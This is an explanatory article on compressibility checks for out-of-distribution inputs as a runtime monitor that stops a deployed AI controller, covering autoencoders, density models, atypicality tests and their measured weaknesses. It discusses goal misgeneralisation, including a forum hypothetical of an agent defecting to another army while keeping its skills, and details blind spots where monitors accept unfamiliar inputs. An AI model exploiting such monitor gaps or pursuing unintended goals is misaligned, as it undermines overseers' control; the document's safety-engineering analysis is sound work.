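# Compressibility checks for out-of-distribution inputs, and whether they can keep deployed AI within its tested behaviour

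## What is the proposal, and what must be true for it to work?

Out-of-distribution detection techniques recognise when a machine-learning system receives inputs unlike those in its training data. A compressibility check is one such technique. It relies on the fact that a compression method tuned to one kind of material compresses that material well and other material badly. A deployed AI system can therefore carry a second model, tuned to the same training data and used only to compress each live input. When too much of an input will not compress, the system treats the input as unfamiliar and a simpler controller takes over.

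Engineers want such checks because a test is evidence only about the conditions it covered. If a driving system completes 10,000 independent trials in daylight without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. This assumes that the system will meet the same mix of situations on the road as it did in the trials. In their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hodge, Paterson and Habli note that developers often make this "closed-world assumption", under which training, test and live data all come from one source. The assumption fails when the system drives at night, so the bound of 3 in 10,000 no longer applies.

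Safety engineers have an older approach to the same problem. They list the conditions under which a system is designed to work, called its operational design domain, and make safety claims only for that domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell when a machine has left its domain in a complex environment, so they want a monitor that runs alongside the machine.

### The forum proposal

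A compact statement of the compressibility check comes from an exchange on the discussion forum LessWrong. In February 2023 Christopher King posted a question there, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function*, about how trained agents fail far from their training data. King recast a remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a conjecture that if a situation is too unfamiliar for a well-trained agent to stay aligned with its designers' aims, the agent will not act intelligently there either. King found this plausible but not certain, and asked whether an agent fighting in an army could defect to another army in strange conditions and keep its fighting skills. Researchers call that kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

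Two replies doubted the conjecture. One commenter thought that a network does much the same thing in deployment as in training, but saw no reason to conclude that it still aims at the same goal. Another suggested that the abstractions good behaviour depends on might break down sooner than those skill depends on.

Another commenter offered an engineering answer. At each step, the machine assembles a frame from all its sensor readings and any values it saved from its previous output. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it, then tries to compress the frame. Because the autoencoder is trained on frames of the usual kind, its codes suit those frames, and the part of a frame it cannot capture is called the residual. The commenter's rule is "If the uncompressible component > threshold, shutdown." Let *s*(*x*) be the size of the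 residual for frame *x*, and let *τ* be the threshold. While *s*(*x*) ≤ *τ*, the learned controller (the trained AI component) chooses the machine's actions. Once *s*(*x*) > *τ*, the machine ignores the learned controller's output, and a lower-level controller brings the hardware to a controlled stop.

The commenter's example was Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, working in a factory. The robot drops a part and goes to retrieve it, a task it has practised in simulation. While doing so, it opens the emergency exit. The scene outside has bright daylight, open sky and buildings in the background, none of which occur in the training data. A code built for factory interiors leaves a huge residual on this scene, so the lower-level controller takes over and the robot stops.

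The rule did not depend on anyone foreseeing the door or settling King's question. Whether skills and goals generalise differently to unfamiliar situations matters much less if the learned controller never acts in them. The commenter thought the rule would fix "a lot of alignment issues" and said Microsoft's Bing Chat already used it, but gave no evidence for the second claim.

The idea has several advantages. The mechanism is an extra network, a subtraction and a comparison, and an engineer can test it separately from the rest of the machine. It also needs no examples of danger, because an autoencoder learns from the ordinary data that developers already hold. A detector for known hazards, by contrast, needs data on each hazard and covers only those on its list. Finally, the check examines the learned controller's inputs, so it works the same way however many parameters the controller has,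 and whether or not anyone can explain how it reaches its outputs.

Gerald Monroe, in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave what may be the best argument for a component of this kind, which he called an "in distribution detector". He argued that if a designer measures how often the system fails on inputs like those in training, and then restricts the system to such inputs, the measured failure rate will also hold in deployment. The designer does not need to know that any particular action is good. Monroe accepted the drawback that the detector turns a general system into a narrow one, with the degree of narrowing depending on the designer's tolerances.

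### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range of inputs, and their frequencies, from which developers drew a system's training examples. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution if it does not. The distribution also includes inputs that were not among the training examples. If a system was trained on photographs of a factory, a new photograph of that factory on a similar day is in-distribution.

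It also differs from the operational design domain, as Hodge and colleagues show with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few pictures of that sign for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a European sign that the data did include, because of how its developers configured the training. A compressibility check should flag the Chinese sign and may flag the rare one. There is no obvious reason for it to flag the last sign, since the autoencoder's training data also includes pictures of it.

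Changes in how often different inputs occur cause a further difficulty. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the relation between an input and its correct label, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The causes they list include fog thicker than the designers planned for and a software module that uses Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit. A check on individual frames can catch a shift that makes individual frames look odd, but some shifts leave every frame looking normal.

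A controller might fail on 0.1% of dry-road frames and 5% of wet-road frames. If 1% of frames in training and testing show wet roads, its overall failure rate there is about 0.15%. In a rainier city where 40% of frames show wet roads, the rate rises to about 2%, roughly fourteen times the tested figure. The training data contain both kinds of frame, so a detector that scores frames one by one can flag none of them.

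A critic in the LessWrong thread raised the problem in general terms, warning that what counts as "off-distribution" is a tricky philosophical question and that the concept may not be quite the right one.

### How to measure a detector

A detector can fail to raise an alarm on an unfamiliar input (a missed detection) or raise one on a familiar input (a false alarm, or false positive). The threshold sets the balance between these errors. Duckietown (2025), a project built around small self-driving robots, describes a trial in which researchers ran a detector based on a β-VAE, a variant of the autoencoder, on one of the robots and used it to stop the robot in front of obstacles. With a lower threshold, the robot stopped farther from the obstacle on average, but the detector also gave more false alarms.

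Each threshold gives a different pair of error rates, so researchers usually report summary figures. The most common is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Another summary figure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

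The two can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose ten familiar frames have the whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and of twenty unfamiliar frames, eighteen score above 10, one scores 6.5 and one scores 2.5. Pairing each unfamiliar frame with each familiar one gives 200 pairs. The eighteen high scorers have the higher score in all 180 of their pairs, the frame at 6.5 in six of its pairs and the frame at 2.5 in two. The unfamiliar frame therefore scores higher in 188 of the 200 pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.94.

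To catch 95% of the unfamiliar frames, or nineteen of the twenty, the threshold must be just below 6.5. The familiar frames with scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 also exceed it, so the false-positive rate at 95% detection is 40%. At this setting, a detector with an apparently excellent AUROC would halt the machine on four in ten familiar frames.

Both figures also leave out how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 100 frames in 100,000 are unfamiliar, and a much better detector catches 95 of them with a false-positive rate of only 1%. The other 99,900 frames produce 999 false alarms, so about 9% of the 1,094 alarms are genuine. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a needless stop.

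To compute a false-positive rate at 95% detection, researchers choose a set of unfamiliar inputs. The developer of a deployed robot does not have the unfamiliar inputs that the robot will meet next year. The developer can still set the threshold from familiar data, for instance at the level that 99% of held-back training frames stay under. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 1% for as long as ordinary conditions hold, but leaves the rate of missed detections unknown. Although the detector can be set up without examples of danger, nobody can measure how much danger it misses without them.

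### Three conditions

For the check to keep a machine safe, three things have to be true:

1. The detector raises an alarm on unfamiliar inputs.
2. While the detector is silent, the system behaves as it did in testing.
3. When the fallback controller takes over, it is safe for it to do so.

The fallback controller is the simpler controller that acts after an alarm, usually a conventional one whose behaviour engineers can analyse. The conditions correspond to the ways in which harm can still come about at any given step:

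*P*(harm) = *P*(harm, silent, unfamiliar) + *P*(harm, silent, familiar) + *P*(harm, alarm)

A detector that reliably fires on unfamiliar inputs shrinks the term for unfamiliar cases where the detector stays silent. Whether an autoencoder can do this depends on whether training it on familiar images alone makes its short code capture only the features of those images, so that it should rebuild other images badly. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) describes this assumption as common. In the factory example, the assumption seems safe for a sunlit street, which looks very little like a workshop. It is less obviously safe for a dim loading bay at dusk. Experiments can test whether it holds, and AUROC and false-positive rates are directly relevant evidence.

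They are much less relevant to the requirement that the system behave as tested while the detector is silent. Even a detector that never missed an unfamiliar input would not change the term for silent, familiar cases, which includes the traffic sign the network failed to learn. The critic on LessWrong went further and argued that a situation can be new in a way that matters and still compress well. The commenter who had proposed the check responded by adding a second test, which compares the machine's predictions with later sensor readings.

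The last term covers harm after an alarm. The factory robot's controlled stop could still cause harm, because it left the robot in an emergency exit. That is usually a nuisance, but people could die if it happened during a fire, when smoke and flashing lights might well set off the detector. A stop also helps only if it comes early enough. In the Duckietown trial, performance depended on how long the detector took to run on the robot's small computer.

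The detector's alarm threshold links these conditions. Lowering it catches more unfamiliar inputs, but the fallback controller then has to handle every step that newly raises an alarm. The risk on those steps now counts towards the term for alarms instead of the two terms for steps without one, and it may be larger or smaller than before. If the threshold is so low that every frame sets off an alarm, the fallback controller runs all the time. The factory robot then never picks up a part, and it is exactly as safe as its fallback controller.

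## How is an input's compressibility measured?

The forum commenter's check scores a frame by how much of it an autoencoder fails to rebuild. Other detectors use a density model, which assigns each possible input a probability density, called its likelihood. Both scores are related to code length, the number of bits needed to describe an input with a code fitted to the training data.

### Why familiar inputs get short codes

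*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) splits every compression method into two stages. A model finds regularities in the data, and a coder turns the modelled data into bits. If the model gives each symbol a probability, the coder can use short codes for common symbols and long codes for rare ones. The ideal code length for a symbol *x* is −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit.

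Suppose a sensor reports one of four symbols, with these frequencies in training:

| Symbol | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No codeword in the table is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends. On data like the training data, the code uses 1.75 bits per symbol on average. This is the entropy of the source, and no lossless code can use fewer bits on average.

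Suppose the sensor then moves to a place where D makes up half of the symbols, C a quarter, and A and B an eighth each. The old code would use an average of 2.625 bits per symbol, while a code fitted to the new place would use only 1.75. The 0.875 extra bits per symbol that come from using a code fitted to the wrong data are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

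However, a single D takes three bits in both places. The code length of one input depends only on how probable that input was in training, so the change of place can be detected only from the average code length over many symbols. The wet-road frames presented the same problem.

An input such as an image or a sentence contains many symbols. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, so its code length is the sum of its symbols' code lengths. Arithmetic coding turns the sequence into one number, and *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives the standard result that the number's expected length is within two bits of the ideal. A detector can therefore compute the probability and take the logarithm, without producing a compressed file.

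A model that predicts better also compresses better. Hurwitz and colleagues report that the general-purpose compressor gzip reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best program as of September 2026, which uses neural networks, reduced it to about 97.

Joint angles and other continuous measurements need one adjustment. Any exact value has probability zero, so models of such data use a density, which is probability per unit of length or volume. To get back to bits, an engineer can round each of an input's *d* measurements to steps of width *δ*. The probability of landing in the same small cell as *x* is then about *p*(*x*)*δ*^*d*, and the code length is about

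−log₂ *p*(*x*) − *d* log₂ *δ*

The second term is the same for every input, so detectors usually drop it and use −log₂ *p*(*x*) alone. The result can be negative, but only the differences between inputs' scores matter for detection. For example, if an angle is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.25, its density there is 4 and its score is −2. With steps of 1/1,024, the dropped term is 10 bits, so the true code length is 8 bits, which is the number needed to choose among the 256 steps in that range.

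### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input *x* into a short code *z*, which is a point in the latent space, and the decoder turns *z* into a rebuilt input *x̂*. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared reconstruction error on the training data:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *x̂*₂)² + …

Since *z* contains fewer numbers than *x*, the networks cannot just copy everything, and they reconstruct the training inputs best by using patterns those inputs share. After training, the detector runs each live input through both networks and uses the reconstruction error as that input's score.

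How well an autoencoder measures compressibility depends heavily on the size of its latent space. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, that an autoencoder with a large latent space and flexible networks can end up copying any input, familiar or not. If the latent space is too small, the autoencoder rebuilds even familiar inputs poorly. Developers have to tune the size for each application.

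Suppose each input consists of two measurements and the short code is a single number. The training points are (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), which all lie on one line. The best encoder averages the two measurements, and the decoder writes that average twice. The point (2,2) is encoded as 2 and decoded as (2,2), with no error.

For the input (2,3), the encoder gives 2.5 and the decoder gives (2.5,2.5). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.1 raises an alarm. The decoder reconstructs the input (2.1,2.3) as (2.2,2.2), with an error of 0.02, so the detector raises no alarm. In general, the error is half the squared difference between the two measurements, so this detector raises an alarm when they differ by more than about 0.45.

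Some definitions divide the sum by the number of measurements, which would turn 0.5 into 0.25. The choice makes no difference as long as the threshold uses the same convention.

Reconstruction error is only part of a code length. To describe *x* exactly, a sender must transmit the short code *z* and then the correction *x* − *x̂*. If the corrections follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in each measurement, transmitting them takes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / (2*σ*² ln 2) bits plus a constant. The squared error therefore reflects the length of the correction but not the length of *z*. In the example, the point (100,100) has the short code 100, far outside the training range of 1 to 3, but its error is zero. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, use points on the same diagonal to show that a non-linear autoencoder can also have this weakness.

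### Density models

A density model scores the whole input, including the part that an autoencoder ignores. Training usually aims to maximise the likelihood of the training data, which is the same as minimising their average code length. The main types of density model differ in how they make the likelihood calculation manageable.

**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) add probabilities to the autoencoder. For each input, the encoder gives a range of plausible short codes, with a mean and a spread, and the decoder gives a rebuilt input plus some random noise. The exact likelihood would require a sum over every possible short code, which is impractical for a neural network. VAEs use a lower bound on it instead:

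log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder rebuilds *x*, averaged over the encoder's plausible codes *q*(*z*|*x*). The second penalises codes that differ from a reference distribution *p*(*z*), usually a standard bell curve, and stands in for the missing description length of *z*. The β-VAE on the Duckietown robot multiplies this penalty by a constant, β. Reversing the sign of the ordinary VAE bound gives an upper estimate of the input's code length, although Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true likelihood can be large.

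**Normalising flows** give an exact likelihood. A flow is a chain of reversible transformations *f* that turns the data into a simple distribution, usually a standard bell curve in every direction. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, describe the simplest detector of this type, which flags an input when its likelihood falls below a preset threshold. The likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

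*p*(*x*) = *p*_Z(*f*(*x*)) · |det(∂*f*/∂*x*)|

Here *p*_Z is the density of the simple distribution, and the determinant measures how much *f* stretches or shrinks the space around *x*. If *f* spreads a small region over a large one, the data were denser before the mapping than after it, so the formula raises the density.

The points on the line can illustrate this if they have some scatter. Suppose a larger training set centres on (2,2), with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and 0.2 across it. A flow can turn the axes to match the line, move the centre to zero and stretch the crosswise direction by a factor of five. The determinant is 5 everywhere, and the density at (2,2) is 5/(2π), about 0.80. The flow moves (2,3) to a point 0.71 units from the centre along the line and 3.54 across it, so its density is about 0.0012. Describing (2,3) therefore takes about 9.4 bits more than (2,2).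 The point (100,100), which the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly, takes thousands of bits more because it is so far from the centre along the line.

Real flows chain many such steps, and neural networks set the amounts. In a common design, each step leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how much to scale and shift the other half. This makes the step easy to reverse and the determinant easy to compute. Unlike an autoencoder, a flow doesn't shorten its input, because its output has just as many numbers. It measures compressibility only through the code length implied by its likelihood.

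A **diffusion model** learns to remove random noise of various strengths that was added to its training data. In doing so, it learns the score function, which gives the direction in which the log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. A developer can compute an input's likelihood by following these directions step by step from the input to pure noise, but each step requires running the model again.

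Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) say in *SCOPED* that diffusion-based detectors usually need 10 to 1,000 runs per input, which is a serious problem for a robot that has to react quickly. Their method needs about a tenth as many runs as comparable ones. It divides the squared length of the score by the local curvature of the log-density, a ratio that should be close to 1 for typical familiar inputs. In a test with a simulated humanoid, the ratio stayed near 1 on the movements used to train the diffusion model and rose when the humanoid performed a different task. The researchers present this as a sanity check because the two tasks were very easy to tell apart.

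Large language models are also density models. They are autoregressive, meaning they assign each piece of text a probability based on the pieces before it, so the code length of a passage is the sum of the code lengths of its pieces.

### Setting the threshold

When developers set the threshold from familiar data, it matters which data they use. By default, the software tool DataEval sets it at the top percentile of reconstruction errors on the training images themselves, according to its documentation, *Out of Distribution Data*.

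That default is probably optimistic. Networks tend to do better on their training examples than on new ones, so more than 1% of new but familiar images are likely to exceed the threshold. Held-out data, which developers keep back from training, avoid this problem.

Suppose a developer scores 999 held-out frames and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, roughly the 99th percentile. If a new frame comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 frames. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties.

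Even for familiar data, the guaranteed 1% is an average over the sets of 999 frames that the developer might have collected. For 95% of these sets, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee also requires the frames to be independent. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one afternoon provide much less information than 999 frames from different days.

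A false-alarm rate of 1% may be too high. For a camera that takes ten frames a second, it means 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 36,000, and the ranking argument would then require at least 35,999 independent held-out frames.

This calibration does not measure how many unfamiliar frames the detector misses. A detector that gave every frame a random score would pass the same calibration but would catch only 1% of unfamiliar frames.

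Training on familiar data does little to close this gap. *Lossless Compression* (2025) points out that when a model learns from normal data alone, nothing directly penalises it for giving anomalies a high probability. The paper suggests that such a model could give some anomalies an arbitrarily large share of probability and still do as well as possible on normal data. This is an overstatement for a density model, because its probabilities must add up to one and any probability it gives to anomalies must come from other inputs.

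Still, the penalty can be tiny. Suppose a model of digital images shifts 1% of its total probability from familiar images to a single unfamiliar one. Each familiar image then takes 0.0145 more bits to encode, which would barely change the training loss. The unfamiliar image takes only 6.6 bits, compared with many thousands for an ordinary photograph, so the detector would rate it as extremely familiar. Density models do give some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones, although the causes are less contrived.

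### Comparing two codes

A threshold on one model's code length can fail even when the model is perfect. If the familiar data are tosses of a fair coin, every sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability and takes 1,000 bits to encode. A sequence of 1,000 heads therefore gets the same score as any other, although anyone who saw it would suspect that the coin was biased.

Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, designed a test that catches such cases. They define a sequence as atypical if some other code can describe it in fewer bits than the best code for normal data. In symbols, the test flags *x* when

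*C*ₜ(*x*) − *C*ₐ(*x*) > 0

where *C*ₜ is the length under the code fitted to normal data and *C*ₐ is the length under the alternative. The alternative is a universal code, which starts without knowledge of the source and adapts to whatever regularities the sequence contains.

For *l* coin tosses, the alternative code length is approximately

*C*ₐ = *l* · *H*(*p̂*) + 1.5 log₂ *l* + *τ*

Here *p̂* is the share of heads in the sequence and *H*(*p̂*) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. The middle term is the code length needed to describe the bias and the length of the sequence. The last term, *τ*, is the fixed code length needed to signal that a different code follows, and it acts as the threshold.

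With *τ* = 10, a sequence of 600 heads in 1,000 tosses takes about 971 + 15 + 10 = 996 bits. This is less than 1,000, so the test flags it. A sequence with 550 heads takes about 1,018 bits and passes. For a fair coin, Høst-Madsen and colleagues bound the probability of a false alarm at 2^(1−*τ*)/*l*^1.5, which is about 6 in 100 million here. The bound requires no held-out data because the normal source is known exactly.

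The test depends on counting the extra bits, even though nobody transmits the sequence, because with enough codes to choose from, some code will fit any sequence well by chance. Høst-Madsen and colleagues also used the test to search for atypical stretches within a long sequence. They proved that if the test left out the bits needed to state a stretch's length, every toss of a fair coin would belong to some atypical stretch.

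Both code lengths are necessary. Suppose the normal source produces ones a third of the time, and a new source produces them two-thirds of the time. A compressor that adapts to each source needs about 0.92 bits per symbol for either, so its code lengths alone cannot distinguish the sources. The code fitted to the normal source needs about 1.25 bits per symbol on the new data, which is about 100 bits more than the adaptive code over 300 symbols.

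For the same reason, the normal code must stop adapting after training. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained a coder on a source that mostly repeated the pattern 101, then tested it on one that mostly repeated 100. When the coder kept adapting during the test, it learned the new pattern so quickly that the difference between the two code lengths almost vanished. When the coder was frozen, the change was obvious. *Physics-Aware, Shannon-Optimal Compression via Arithmetic Coding for Distributional Fidelity* (2026) also freezes its model after fitting it to reference data. It then compares the average code lengths of two samples under that model, without an alternative code.

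The evidence for atypicality on real data is suggestive but limited. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained their coder on human DNA and found fragments of bacterial and viral DNA that they had inserted into other human sequences. They also found an abnormal stretch in a heart-rate recording. These were individual demonstrations without error rates, and their software was too slow to find atypical stretches of DNA longer than a few hundred symbols. *Coding of Graphs with Application to Graph Anomaly Detection* (2018) cites a stronger theoretical result. For sources that a finite-state machine can generate, the detection rate approaches 1 and the false-alarm rate approaches 0 as the sequence grows, but a robot may have to act well before it has a long enough sequence.

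*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Maximum Entropy Coding* (Abolfazli, Zaeri Amirani and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to continuous data. The method uses a normalising flow to turn familiar data into a bell-curve distribution, then checks whether a different distribution would describe a batch of transformed inputs in fewer bits. It needs a batch because a single point gives too little information to justify a new distribution.

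The researchers tested their method on batches of handwritten digits against a rival that uses only the flow's likelihood. On digits with altered brightness, mostly darkened, their method had an AUROC of 0.88 with batches of 50 images and 0.95 with batches of 200. The rival scored 0.43 and 0.32, worse than guessing. On slightly zoomed digits, the rival did better, scoring 0.94 against 0.79 with batches of 50. The researchers had to shrink the images to 8 by 8 pixels to avoid numerical problems. Such a detector would need five seconds to collect a batch of 50 from a camera recording ten frames a second, so it suits gradual changes in conditions better than sudden ones, such as a door opening.

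### General-purpose compressors

It is also possible to measure familiarity without training any model. If two files share patterns, a compressor such as gzip can use the first to shorten its description of the second. The normalised compression distance turns this into a number:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Here *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of *x*, and *xy* is the two files joined. In an illustration by Hurwitz and colleagues, two strings with a shared pattern compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 bytes together, which gives a distance of (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. A third string compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 with the first, so its distance from the first is 0.80. A detector could store familiar examples and raise an alarm when a live input is far from all of them.

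Unlike a threshold on code length, this method measures how closely an input resembles particular stored examples. A rare input with a long code can still be close to one of them, while a simple input that compresses well on its own can be far from them all. The method works on any kind of file. Hurwitz and colleagues found compression-based methods especially effective at classifying malware, where neural networks have trouble learning useful features.

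Camera images are harder to compare because the compressor has to find patterns across both files, and gzip usually looks back over only 32 kilobytes. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 920 kilobytes, so gzip can't compare the second frame with most of the first. When files are too large for this window, the distance between them rises towards 1 even if they are similar.

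A stronger compressor does not reliably solve the problem. *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz et al., 2024) reports that neural compressors compressed better than traditional ones across datasets, but that the resulting distances were better for classification on some datasets and worse on others. Hurwitz and colleagues think the likely reason is that joining two texts produces a sequence unlike anything in the language model's training data, which makes the compressor's own input out-of-distribution.

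Høst-Madsen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Two long sequences of fair coin tosses share no patterns, so with an ideal compressor the distance between them would be about 1, the same as the distance between a fair sequence and a biased one. So when familiar data are mostly noise, two familiar inputs can look as different from each other as a familiar input does from an unfamiliar one.

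## Do autoencoders fail to rebuild what they were not trained on?

A detector based on reconstruction error relies on an autoencoder rebuilding unfamiliar inputs badly. Training lowers the error on familiar inputs but leaves the error on all other inputs unconstrained. Many unfamiliar inputs do have large errors, but researchers have also found that an autoencoder can rebuild some inputs almost perfectly even when those inputs look nothing like the training data.

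### Inputs far from the training data

Bouman and Heskes prove that a linear autoencoder always has this weakness. In such a network, each number in the code is a weighted sum of the input's measurements, and each rebuilt measurement is a weighted sum of the code's numbers. A well-trained linear autoencoder with *d* numbers in its code keeps the *d* directions along which the training data vary most and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix *V* hold those directions, and *x* is a row of measurements taken relative to the training average, encoding and decoding together amount to

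*x̂* = *x* *V* *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* have length one and are at right angles to each other, so *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. Any input of the form *a* = *c* *V*ᵀ, where *c* is a list of *d* numbers, is therefore rebuilt as *c* *V*ᵀ*V* *V*ᵀ = *c* *V*ᵀ = *a*, with an error of exactly zero. This is true however large *c* is, so the inputs with zero error form an infinite line if the code has one number and an infinite plane if it has two.

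For the training points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), that line is the diagonal. Even (1000,1000) lies on it and so has no error, while (2,3), which is near the training data, has an error of 0.5. If the two measurements came from a pair of thermometers on a motor, this detector would raise an alarm when they disagreed by a degree, but not when both showed the same dangerously high temperature.

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, and most apply a function called ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders to compress synthetic data points from two numbers to one. When the training data formed a single cloud of 100 points, the autoencoder reconstructed points nearly perfectly in a region well outside the cloud, and better there than in much of the area the cloud covered. A larger network trained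 on points scattered around a parabola had the same problem.

Their explanation is that each ReLU unit switches on or off at some boundary. Beyond the last boundary in a given direction, no more units switch, so the network behaves linearly. The reconstruction is not always exact, and the error may grow slowly with distance instead of staying at zero.

Units that level off for large inputs, such as sigmoids, avoid most of this. In the same experiments, a sigmoid autoencoder reconstructed inputs well only within the range of the data. But deep sigmoid networks are hard to train, because the levelled-off parts pass back very little of the training signal, and image autoencoders mostly use ReLU in all but the last layer.

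Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a code far from those of the training images and decoded it. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but was not recognisable as any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Any error threshold that accepts even one training image would also accept this one.

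That image came from a deliberate search, so it proves that a blind spot exists but not that a camera would often produce such an image. Whether a blind spot appeared depended on the digits used and on the network's random starting values, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Two autoencoders with the same design can therefore have different blind spots even if they reconstruct familiar images equally well, and testing them on familiar images won't show what those blind spots are.

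Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before relying on a detector. With a two-number code, a developer can check a grid of codes. Longer codes need an optimisation method that searches for well-rebuilt images. Such a search can find a blind spot but can't show that there are none. A person also has to judge the results, because not every well-rebuilt image outside the main body of data is a problem. For example, one region Bouman and Heskes found contained slanted 1s, which were rare in training but still 1s.

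### Inputs between clusters of training data

An autoencoder can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs that fall in gaps within the training data. Suppose the points on the diagonal form two clusters, one from (1,1) to (3,3) and one from (11,11) to (13,13), perhaps because a robot carries either light parts or heavy ones. The autoencoder rebuilds (7,7) perfectly, although nothing like it occurred in training.

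Non-linear autoencoders can also accurately rebuild inputs unlike their training data. In Bouman and Heskes's synthetic experiments, both ReLU and sigmoid networks had an area of low reconstruction error between two clusters of training data. Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on images of 0s and 1s, and found an image blending the two digits that had an error of 0.022. The lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

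*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of how an autoencoder can rebuild inputs unlike those it was trained on. If the training inputs lie on two lines that cross at the origin, a linear autoencoder that rebuilds every point on both lines must also rebuild every sum of those points. These sums fill a plane, most of which is far from both lines. A non-linear network could rebuild only the points on the lines, but ordinary training doesn't penalise it for rebuilding others too.

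They repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the familiar digits and scored real images of the other digits instead of constructed ones. Errors were large for the 8s but small for the 1s, which fits the idea that a 1 lies within the space spanned by the strokes of 4, 5 and 7. The AUROC over all the unfamiliar digits was 0.866, so the detector was useful on average but poor at detecting 1s.

### The dispute over narrow codes

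Some researchers attribute unwanted reconstruction to a large latent space, which lets the autoencoder copy its input. But Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) prove in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that an autoencoder cannot copy every input if its latent code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it.

The proof does not rule out that the autoencoder can copy some unfamiliar inputs. If the example has a third measurement, the training points become (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3), and the one-number code is less than half the size of the input. The autoencoder then cannot copy every input, as the proof shows, but it still copies (1000,1000,1000). Bouman and Heskes made the same point in their digit experiments, where they chose a two-number code because it is far below the limit.

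In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) at CERN reports a more direct test. It trained an autoencoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from collisions that produce top quarks, and wanted to use reconstruction error to pick out hypothetical jets that contain dark matter. Each jet had eight measurements, which the autoencoder compressed into a code of six numbers. The AUROC was close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, and codes of five, four, three and two numbers gave the same result.

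The AUROC rose at the start of training, then fell to chance level while the autoencoder was still getting better at rebuilding familiar jets. Practitioners usually keep the version with the lowest error on held-out familiar data, but here that version was useless as a detector.

Code size still matters, but no rule gives the best size. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, found that a narrow code helps to catch local abnormalities. The best size differed between datasets and tended to be larger where healthy images vary more. Yamaç and colleagues, by contrast, raised the AUROC on their digits from 0.866 to 0.893 by widening the code from two numbers to nine, because two were too few to preserve the differences between 4s, 5s and 7s.

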